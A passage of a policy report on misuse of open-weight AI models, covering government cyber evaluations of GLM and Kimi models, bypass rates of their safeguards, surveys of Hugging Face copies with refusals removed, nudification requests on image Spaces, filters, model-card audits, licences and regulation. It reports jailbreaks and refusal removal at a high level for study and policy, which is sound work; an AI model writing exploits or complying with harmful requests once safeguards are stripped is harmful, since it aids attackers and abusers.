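CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, so it tested what a person who downloads the model would get. It tested the American models with their filters on, as they are for the public. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts and did not test copies with the refusals removed.

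CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or to attack a simulated company network.

Kimi K3 was only moderately good at either. It scored 32% on the full set of 41 browser-engine tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

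Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone first gave it access. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

The next major release, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was more capable, which made any weakness in its safeguards more serious. Z.AI trained it specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.AI considered the model so good at this that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

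Despite that work, the safeguards were still easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published the study through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, so an independent replication of the comparison would be worthwhile. But CAISI, which does not sell models, had found similar gaps in GLM-5.2.

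*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reports two more of Anthropic's results. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

A refusal test shows how a model responds to a tester's request. It can't show whether anyone with bad intentions has made the same request or would succeed against a defended target. The exploit tests come closer to measuring danger, but they used flaws that defenders already knew about. Refusal rates on openly malicious questions are weak evidence of how a model will handle long technical tasks, so a developer preparing a disclosure should report results for both.

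### A survey of copies without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what people do with released models after removing their safeguards. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and also went through everything published by 15 people or groups already known for this work. It found 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 then sorted, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant.

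| Type of repository | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3,471 | A model from which someone deliberately removed the safeguards |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 | An existing copy of that kind, repackaged to run on ordinary computers |
| Merges | 547 | A blend of such a copy with another model |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | Harmful data |
| Total | 12,360 | |

Compression stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many laptops. About 41% of the repositories held models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights.

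The original models had an average of 2.4 compressed versions each, but one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

Production also sped up, from about 89 originals a month over 22 months to about 338 a month after November 2025, when a new tool let people remove refusals with a single command. Before then, they needed to understand how the model worked internally. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

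The tool accounts for a little over half of the originals published in the later period. If that share held throughout, people using other methods still produced around 155 a month, well above the earlier total. So some of the growth must have another cause, such as the larger number of good open-weight models to modify.

People tend to remove safeguards from the most popular models. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models make up 84% of the modified Western models whose origin 10a Labs could identify, and Alibaba's Qwen makes up 80% of the Chinese ones. Chinese models went from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide use, since the most prolific producers modify whatever is available. Any developer that releases a popular model should therefore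 expect others to publish copies without safeguards, and a disclosure can treat this as nearly certain.

These counts are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. The figures are for repositories, so the same weights can appear several times in different formats. The survey also leaves out private copies and other hosting sites, such as China's ModelScope.

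Other counts differ because they define and find the models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had identified more than 11,000 modified models by August 2025. Its method starts from a few known examples and traces which models were fine-tuned, merged or compressed to make others. This can find copies that a keyword search would miss because their names and descriptions don't indicate the modification, but it can also wrongly include models that are only related to suspicious ones. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on tags chosen by uploaders. All three methods found thousands of models, but none provides a reliable total.

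Most of the copies in the 10a Labs survey are small and would have limited value to a skilled attacker, but that is no longer true of all such copies. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as unrestricted. The maker of one GLM-5.3 version said it still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Few people own hardware that can run models this large, but they can rent it.

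### What people build with the copies

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and narrowed 44,705 candidate projects to 1,643 that used, recommended or defaulted to a model without safeguards. General chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. The rest included sexual role-play and storytelling programs.

The survey classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The ambiguous category is broad enough to include a program that summarises documents and a chatbot for adults who don't want their requests refused.

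Few of these projects seem to have attracted much attention. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and these projects had about 11,600 in total, an average of seven each. One of the malicious tools had 201. But stars are a weak guide to criminal use, since someone who runs a fraud tool has no reason to endorse it in public.

People who can't run a model themselves can use one through a messaging app or a commercial service. At least 110 of the projects connect a model to Telegram, where anyone can message it as they would a contact. One commercial service competes by advertising its lack of restrictions. It paid the maker of a well-known family of modified models to produce a version for it, reportedly with a refusal rate of 2.2%. Volunteers have since repackaged that version 73 times. The service sells access to a similar model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

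The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began several months before the release of the tool that sped up the removal of refusals, and it coincided with the growth of a library that lets users install a model with one command. About 43% of the projects refer to that library in their instructions, while 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing suggests that many users take whatever is easiest to install, though it doesn't prove that convenience caused the growth.

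### Why removing a copy achieves little

When a hosting site removes an original model, repackaged versions of it remain available. Other people have usually published these under their own accounts, in several file formats and sometimes on other sites. Only 24% of the producers in the survey also redistributed models, so closing a producer's account seldom affects the people who spread the copies.

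One large redistributor disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The account had published 936 compressed versions, 11% of the total. According to the survey, copies of these versions still circulate elsewhere.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November. Five contained a hidden program that gives an outsider control of the user's computer. The largest campaign presented its two files as "uncensored" models, which put people who wanted a model without safeguards at risk. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available from another library.

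The survey's findings also support acting against redistributors. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions, while 61% of producers had published only one original. A hosting site that stopped those three accounts would affect far more of the supply than one that pursued producers. The largest of the three repackages models on request and has had about 3,000 public discussions with users, so closing it would also make new originals less likely to become available quickly in a form that runs on laptops.

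The effect might not last long, because compression is largely automatic and other people could take over the work. One of the three accounts converts far more ordinary models than modified ones. A site could refuse only the modified models, but it would then have to check each upload.

Removing a model can still reduce casual use, particularly if a popular library stops offering one that many people install by default. A developer can fairly say that removal makes the model less convenient to get.

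### What hosting sites forbid and remove

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A general-purpose model without refusals can do some of these things, but its maker may not have designed it to do so. Hugging Face must therefore judge the maker's intention, often from little more than the model's name and description.

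In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had named as a model for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another GLM-5.3 version without refusals, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other makers were openly advertising models for attacks. One said it had tested its model by having it write ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

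Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the site acted on a rule, on a complaint or by chance. If it acted because of the name, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a blander one. Conditions that users accept with a click don't keep out anyone willing to lie.

People who study or make these models disagree about whether a site should host them. Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". The developer of a widely used removal tool said the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought offering the resulting models to everyone was very different.

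Woodward's distinction matters for judging marginal risk. A public copy adds almost nothing for a skilled group, which could make its own in an afternoon, but it adds more for people who lack the skill or would not bother. The survey's installation figures suggest there are many such people. Some have good reasons to want such a model. A security team, for example, may need to reproduce an attack that the original model refuses to discuss.

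Anyone can report a repository, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that doing so opens a public discussion, whereas the site's moderation team reviews reports about individual comments. A victim of sexual images may not want to say publicly which model someone made of them, and a public report of a dangerous model could point others to it.

GitHub's policy forbids AI projects that are designed to create, or that encourage or even suggest, child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub looks at each project in context, including how its maker has configured and marketed it. The policy is wider than a rule about design alone because it can cover a general tool whose instructions encourage abuse, though that coverage depends on what the maker chooses to write.

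### Image and video models

Misuse of image and video models is better documented than misuse of language models, partly because the models' purpose is often obvious. People who fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person can share the change as a small LoRA file, and the file's name often identifies the person and the kind of image.

Such files can also reappear on another site after one site bans them. In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

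Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes consent as central to the site's approach, and the policy also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. Yet in 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, and that they were not difficult to find. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported similar add-ons for American political figures, none of them behind an age check. Hugging Face had had a year since the first article to look for such files.

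These investigations show that the tools exist and break the site's rules, but not how often people use them. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) come closer to measuring use in *Unmoderated by Design*. They work for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, and studied Hugging Face Spaces, demonstration pages where visitors can run a model in their browser without installing anything.

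The researchers first asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, in one short sentence, to undress the person in a picture. The picture was AI-generated so that the test would harm nobody. Seven models complied, and the researchers did not have to disguise the request or change any weights.

They then set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded visitors' requests for one week. The Spaces' names and descriptions did not suggest sexual use, and every request returned an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages.

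| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Aimed at a child | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

(The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.) Of the requests to undress or sexualise someone, 95% targeted women. Few involved a recognisable public figure, and most seemed to concern ordinary people, so safeguards that block celebrities' names would miss nearly all of these requests.

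Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum for such pages, because they did nothing to attract sexual requests. But the figure could be too high as an estimate of what visitors in general want. The researchers deliberately collected no information that would identify users, so they counted requests rather than people, and someone who saw an error message may have tried again in different words. People whose requests other services had refused may have been more likely to look for a small, unfamiliar page. Some of the uploaded pictures may have shown people who do not exist. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions.

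Despite these doubts, the experiment recorded hundreds of real attempts in a week on a few obscure pages. No comparable public record exists of what people ask of language models without safeguards. Modified image generators have also been found to be the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Together, these findings make abusive image generation the clearest case of foreseeable misuse, and a developer that releases an image-editing model can't reasonably call it hypothetical.

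### Filters that come with a model

Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, so that companies using the model don't have to build their own. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, comes with one called SafetyChecker, which blocks explicit images.

Honest deployers can test a separate filter on their own traffic and replace it when a better one comes out. The filter also keeps checking answers as before if a deployer accidentally weakens the main model's refusals by fine-tuning the model.

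People who run their own copy can still delete the lines of code that call the filter. Honest companies keep the filter because they have customers, a reputation and legal duties, but someone who wants images it blocks has no such reason to keep it.

Many deployers with no apparent bad intent also leave out filters. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had an AI model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of those checked their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The audit covered only the code written by each Space's author, so it could have missed checks elsewhere, such as in an outside service the Space relied on.

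The few pages with a check mostly used SafetyChecker, which suggests that people are more likely to use a filter if it comes ready-made with the model. A developer could switch its filter on in the standard code that users copy. Users could still turn it off deliberately, but they would no longer leave it out through ignorance or haste.

An accurate filter can still prevent little misuse if few services run it. The filter for Tern-70B, an invented model, blocked 54 of 60 harmful requests, or 90%. If only 3% of services ran it and harmful requests were spread evenly across all services, it would block 2.7% of those requests. The true share would probably be lower, because abusers would move to services without the filter.

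It is also hard to measure how much protection a filter adds to a model's own refusals. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on its developer's service, which had a filter, with the downloaded weights on another company's servers, which had no filter. But the model reasoned before answering in the first setup and not in the second, so any difference could come from the filter, the reasoning or both. A cleaner test would run the same weights and settings with and without the filter.

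Filters that check one message at a time may miss the kind of task on which CAISI tested GLM-5.2, because each step, such as reading a program or checking why it crashed, looks like ordinary software work. A developer that supplies a filter should say whether it tested the filter on long tasks, which languages it tested, and how often the filter blocked harmless requests. Deployers need the last figure most, since they will be tempted to switch off a filter that annoys customers.

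### Hacking, fraud and terrorism

Download counts are a poor measure of harm. Someone may download a model and never use it, automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, and one person with a single copy can commit hundreds of frauds. Counting modified copies shows what is available to abusers, and counting malicious software projects shows what some people wanted to build, but neither shows how many victims there were.

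There is some direct evidence of criminal use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly use models without safeguards to run the malicious services they sell to others. Buyers of such a service don't need to know which model it uses or how someone removed its refusals. This evidence doesn't establish how many attacks would have failed without the models.

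The difficulty of tracing an attack to a model became clear in October 2026, when so many critical software flaws emerged that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise then. He also read reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were finding and repairing flaws. He cautioned that thefts from cryptocurrency companies are a poor indicator of new harm, because such thefts have long been common in that industry.

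A rise in published flaws could come from defenders, attackers or both, and it doesn't show whether they used open or closed models. An exploit carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no user account for investigators to examine. Using a closed model can leave such a record, so known cases may overstate the role of closed models in crime relative to open ones.

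Terrorist use is harder still to observe. Attackers have tended to favour cheap, simple and familiar tools, and a model that runs on a home computer without refusing requests fits that description. Police may find one on a seized computer, but a case can take months or years to reach court, and court cases cover only people who were caught. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. A documented case would not establish the size of the risk either, because it would not show how much the model had helped the attacker.

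Developers could search hosting sites for modified copies of their own models, test the most popular ones and publish the results as an update to the original disclosure. A hypothetical update might state that the first copy without refusals appeared three days after release and kept nearly all of the model's ability, and that a hosting site removed it but four repackaged versions remain. The update would not cover what happens on private machines, but a company deciding whether to run the filter, or a security team deciding how quickly to install patches, would know that the released safeguards no longer protect against anyone willing to spend a few minutes searching.

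## What developers publish in practice, including use policies and licences

Few developers publish a disclosure useful enough to update after release. Casper and colleagues found large gaps in the technical reports of 16 well-known models, and Chae and colleagues also found large gaps in a coarser check of 500 model cards. Some developers also publish acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses, but these bind users only under certain legal conditions and are very hard to enforce once people have downloaded the weights.

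### Technical reports for 16 models

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of 16 models for five kinds of safeguard. They selected ten language models in October 2025 by taking the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, counting only organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year. These models include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. The other six are image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes.

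| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests under tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance tools, which help trace where a copy came from | 0 | 0 |

Of the 80 possible entries, 71 are blank, and the other nine vary in length. IBM gave data selection a whole section in its report on Granite 3.3. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote about a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences about Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The only entry for tampering tests is OpenAI's separate paper on fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm.

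The six mentions of data selection make developers' practice look better than it is because, as Casper and colleagues point out, some of them describe safety training late in a model's development. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data is a different measure, and it has withstood fine-tuning better than any other tried so far.

The researchers suggest that a blank entry may mean the developer didn't use these methods, used them without reporting it, or had no effective method to use. The lack of an effective method is a plausible explanation for tamper-resistant training, since outside testers have broken every version they have examined closely. But it is a weak reason for leaving out tampering tests, since a simple one costs very little.

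The audit also left out separate filters, because anyone who has the weights can switch them off. It therefore understates what some developers offered to honest deployers. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all published filter models that companies can run alongside their main models, and Stable Diffusion, whose row is blank, comes with an image filter.

### Counting words in 500 model cards

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found model cards for 498 of them (99.6%) and an explicit licence for 425 (85.0%). They counted 376 (75.2%) as having safety-specific fields, but only 106 (21.2%) cited an acceptable use policy.

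The researchers measured the cards' coverage by searching them for keywords in 12 risk categories, based on a framework from the US standards institute NIST. Keywords about information security appeared in 288 cards, those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) dangers in 256, and those about harmful bias in 183.

These counts show only that a word appears in a card, not that the developer tested anything. Many of the keywords are also ordinary technical words. The CBRN list includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the information-security list includes "capabilities" and "availability". For example, the invented sentence "The model's capabilities include writing synthetic data and interacting with software environments" would register in five categories, including CBRN dangers, environmental impact and obscene or abusive content (because of "synthetic").

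A sentence such as "After fine-tuning that cost $150, the model wrote working exploits for 21 of 60 known flaws" would be far more useful, but it could match none of the keywords. Longer cards also tend to contain more keywords, whatever they are about. The count of 256 cards therefore doesn't measure how many developers considered weapons, and the true number could be much lower.

Comparing developers is more informative, because the same crude measure applies to all of them. Cards from Meta and Google contained many keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers grouped the cards by textual similarity, the groups mostly matched the developers. Each company seems to write its cards in the same style for strong and weak models.

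Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords across the 500 models. All of the models were popular, and a noisy measure can hide a weak relationship, so this result does not rule out a link between popularity and documentation. Still, a company choosing a model cannot assume that a widely used one is well documented.

The Qwen models matter most here because so many people build on them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as for Meta's Llama. In February, 69% of the new fine-tuned and adapted models it tracked started from Qwen. Someone who publishes a modified copy can pass on only the safety information that came with the original, so if the original model card contains little, everyone who uses or builds on later versions has little too.

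### Releases in 2026

Both audits mainly describe models from 2025 or earlier, and some developers have since begun to report staged releases. Z.AI gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and Thinking Machines Lab first offered Inkling 2 Small as a closed service. Tests of how models behave after tampering remain rare, and Thinking Machines Lab ran some but published no scores.

Moonshot AI also offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights. When it announced the model, the company said it would release the weights by 27 July and settle technical details with its partners in the meantime (Kimi, 2026). The delay was for practical reasons, but the British and American government testers used it to examine the model.

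NVIDIA's own card for Kimi K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "undisclosed", and notes that Moonshot's model card does not identify the pretraining datasets. A reader of Moonshot's card could not tell what the model had learned about dangerous subjects. Three months later, Moonshot published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts it had made to the training data, a comparison that few other developers have offered.

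Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Fine-tuning can undo that training, so the important question is whether the model would still meet the thresholds afterwards. This is pressing because users can run the model without a hosting company that might keep a filter in place. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on a high-end desktop computer.

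*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for reasons of security and performance. This may have been Meta's most effective mitigation. Outsiders could better judge the next open release if Meta stated which reason was decisive and what level of ability would have been too dangerous to release.

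Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December, has a company-wide framework meant to keep its most advanced models from exposing abilities that could create severe risks. Such a framework sets out what a company intends to do. Someone deciding whether to host Ergo also needs the model's test results, including what it can do after someone removes its refusals.

NVIDIA gives more concrete information in a safety file for one of its Nemotron 3 models. The model had to score at least 95% on a test covering 13 kinds of harmful content, with no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. People also reviewed every answer about suicide and self-harm. NVIDIA disclosed the standard it set, whereas OpenAI would not reveal its own thresholds even to METR. But NVIDIA's test covers only the model as supplied, not modified versions of it.

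### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023.

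Part of the fall comes from a stricter test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The set of companies also changed. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

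Companies that release their main model's weights scored above average as a group, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama account for about 70% of the open-model downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, so most of those downloads were of models from the less transparent companies.

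The index covers much more than misuse, and a company could gain many points by describing its energy use or data suppliers, so the findings about safety tests are more relevant here. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish evaluation results but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a model may have scored well partly because it had seen the questions in training.

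Information about training data is becoming scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its data. Without the data, outsiders cannot check a developer's claim to have filtered it.

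### How a use policy becomes binding

An acceptable use policy can forbid anything from fraud to military use, but it binds users only if they have agreed to it, for example by clicking "I accept" before downloading, or possibly if they clearly had notice of the terms and went ahead. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to such terms. Chae and colleagues observe that a policy is weaker still if the model card doesn't cite it.

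Open-source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright. The owner lets everyone copy the work on certain conditions, and anyone who copies it without meeting them infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to them. This works for software because courts accept that programmers are the authors of their code. It may not work for weights, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights automatically. Courts have not settled the question, but Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than code to qualify.

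Suppose Ana accepts a developer's licence, downloads a model, removes its refusals and publishes a compressed copy without the licence. Ben downloads that copy and uses it for fraud. The developer can accuse Ana of breaking the licence. Ben never agreed to it, so if the weights have no copyright protection, the developer may have no claim against him under it. This situation is common, given how many repackaged copies are in circulation.

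### Why permissive licences conflict with use policies

Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4% had permissive licences, which let people use, change and share a work with few conditions. The most common was Apache 2.0, with 223 models, followed by the MIT licence with 63. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude any field of use. A licence that forbids weapons research therefore does not count as open source.

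The Apache 2.0 licence can conflict with a developer's separate use policy. It gives broad permission to use and modify the work and does not require the user to accept anything. It lists all the conditions for redistributing the work, and none of them concerns what the work is used for. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a policy against using it for surveillance, a user can argue that the licence permits surveillance. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

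The most important example is Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy on a separate web page, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share of models with a use policy, from 21.2% to 40.4%, without making Qwen users any more likely to know about it.

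Some developers apply different terms to different models. DeepSeek has written its own licence agreement, with a list of forbidden uses attached. But its distilled models, which it made by training other companies' smaller models on a larger model's answers, come with the MIT licence plus the terms of the smaller model used. A company that uses several distilled models has to check the terms of each one.

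### What custom licences add

Developers can remove the conflict by writing the use policy into the licence. The table compares five sets of terms described by Chae and colleagues. All five forbid causing harm or infringing rights, breaking the law, and deceiving people.

| Model | Where the policy is | Examples of further limits | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | In the licence | Failing to make required disclosures | End the licence |
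| Gemma | In the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restrict use |
| DeepSeek | Attached to the company's own licence | Military use | Restrict use |
| Stable Diffusion | In a "responsible AI" licence | Certain medical and legal uses | Restrict use |
| Qwen | On a separate web page, with Apache 2.0 as the usual licence | High-risk uses | Issue warnings or remove material |

The terms for Llama are clearer than those for Qwen because the permission and the restrictions are in one document. Users who accept the licence also accept the use policy, and they lose the right to use the model if they break that policy. A company has a strong reason to comply because its customers and investors may ask whether it has the right to use the software it depends on.

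The threat of losing a licence means little to a fraudster, because a downloaded model keeps working after the licence ends and someone already risking prison is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. Restrictions, warnings and removal work best against users whose accounts the developer can close. A developer should therefore list its licence as a mitigation for careless or overambitious companies, but should not count on it to stop deliberate abuse.

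Newer releases also come with custom terms, such as Moonshot AI's "Kimi K3 License" for Kimi K3 and Amazon's licence for Ergo. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, describes Amazon's licence as more generous than its name suggests, though it is not an open-source licence. A custom licence gives the developer more control over the wording, but users have another document to read, and someone who merges two models may have to satisfy both sets of terms.

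Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for models as a standard alternative, which would save companies from comparing dozens of different licences. It would attach a use policy, replace the copyright notice with a model card, cover rights other than copyright, and state whether people may train other models on the outputs. However, it would not qualify as open source or help developers discover violations.

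### Has anyone enforced these terms?

There is very little evidence that developers enforce use policies against people who download their models. The court decisions that Chae and colleagues cite concern ordinary software and websites, and none involves a developer suing over the misuse of model weights. Most cases would fail because the developer would never learn about the misuse. A developer that did would still have to identify the person, show that they had agreed to the terms, and perhaps pursue them in another country.

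Hosting sites do most of the visible enforcement. Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 designed for hacking, and Civitai banned models of real people. Neither site had to prove a breach of contract in court to do so. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits are impractical and instead suggest making users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, giving communities a structured way to report misuse, rewarding well-documented models with badges or better visibility, and letting sites remove models repeatedly linked to harm. These measures could influence people who depend on a site or care about their reputation, but someone who already has a copy could ignore them.

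Use policies can also discourage safety research. The licence that NVIDIA uses for some of its models has a clause about users who bypass, disable or weaken a safety guardrail. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to test how easily its refusals can be removed does this too. Good-faith researchers are usually identifiable, so they have more to fear from a clause like NVIDIA's than anonymous abusers do. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research. A developer can solve this problem in a paragraph, by permitting tests of its safeguards and saying where to send the results.

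### Why developers publish so little

Cost is one reason developers don't publish more, since someone has to run the tests, write up the results and keep them current. But developers already have much of the information. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index first asked companies to submit reports, in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Tampering tests cost more than answering a questionnaire, and how much more depends on the attacker being simulated. Almost any developer can afford to test what happens when a model's refusals are removed. Fewer can afford to train a model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so a small company could reasonably limit such tests to its most capable models.

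Developers that delay a release also risk being overtaken by competitors. In October 2026, Reflection and Mistral announced scores for new models, and Meta published the weights of a better model before either company had released its own (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). A company facing such competition has little incentive to test for another two weeks. It may also fear that disclosing details of its training data would help rivals.

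The fear of helping competitors is reasonable for a full data recipe but not for most of what deployers need. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the cost of removing its refusals or from its hacking score afterwards, and could download the model and measure both anyway. IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM and the other two top scorers in 2025 all sold mainly to other companies, which may value openness more than consumers do.

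Fear of liability is strongest for training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a developer that lists its sources may make the next claim easier to bring. A developer may also worry that a victim's lawyer would use a published threat analysis to show that the developer knew of the danger. The analysis could also help the developer's defence by showing that it looked for problems and warned people about them. How a court would weigh the two is uncertain, and that alone may lead a cautious legal department to publish less.

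Publishing test results can also damage a company's reputation. The hacking scores that Moonshot published for Kimi K3.1 Pro left it open to the charge of safetywashing, while a developer that publishes no figures gives critics less evidence to use against it. Wan and colleagues see a related pattern among five of the largest American companies, which all scored in the middle of the index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, and they do not expect market forces to improve several of the weakest areas.

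Chae and colleagues give developers a more self-interested reason to publish, because staying silent while disclosure is voluntary makes stricter regulation more likely. Companies may respond by telling governments more but not the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. A regulator can use a confidential report to question a developer that still controls its model, but the hosting companies and security teams that have to deal with an open-weight model would not see the report.

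## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union and California now require developers of the largest AI models to publish or report how they manage severe risks, and New York will follow in January 2027. These laws cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which leaves out many open-weight models. They also place few duties on people who modify a model after its release.

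### How the thresholds work

Regulators count the arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

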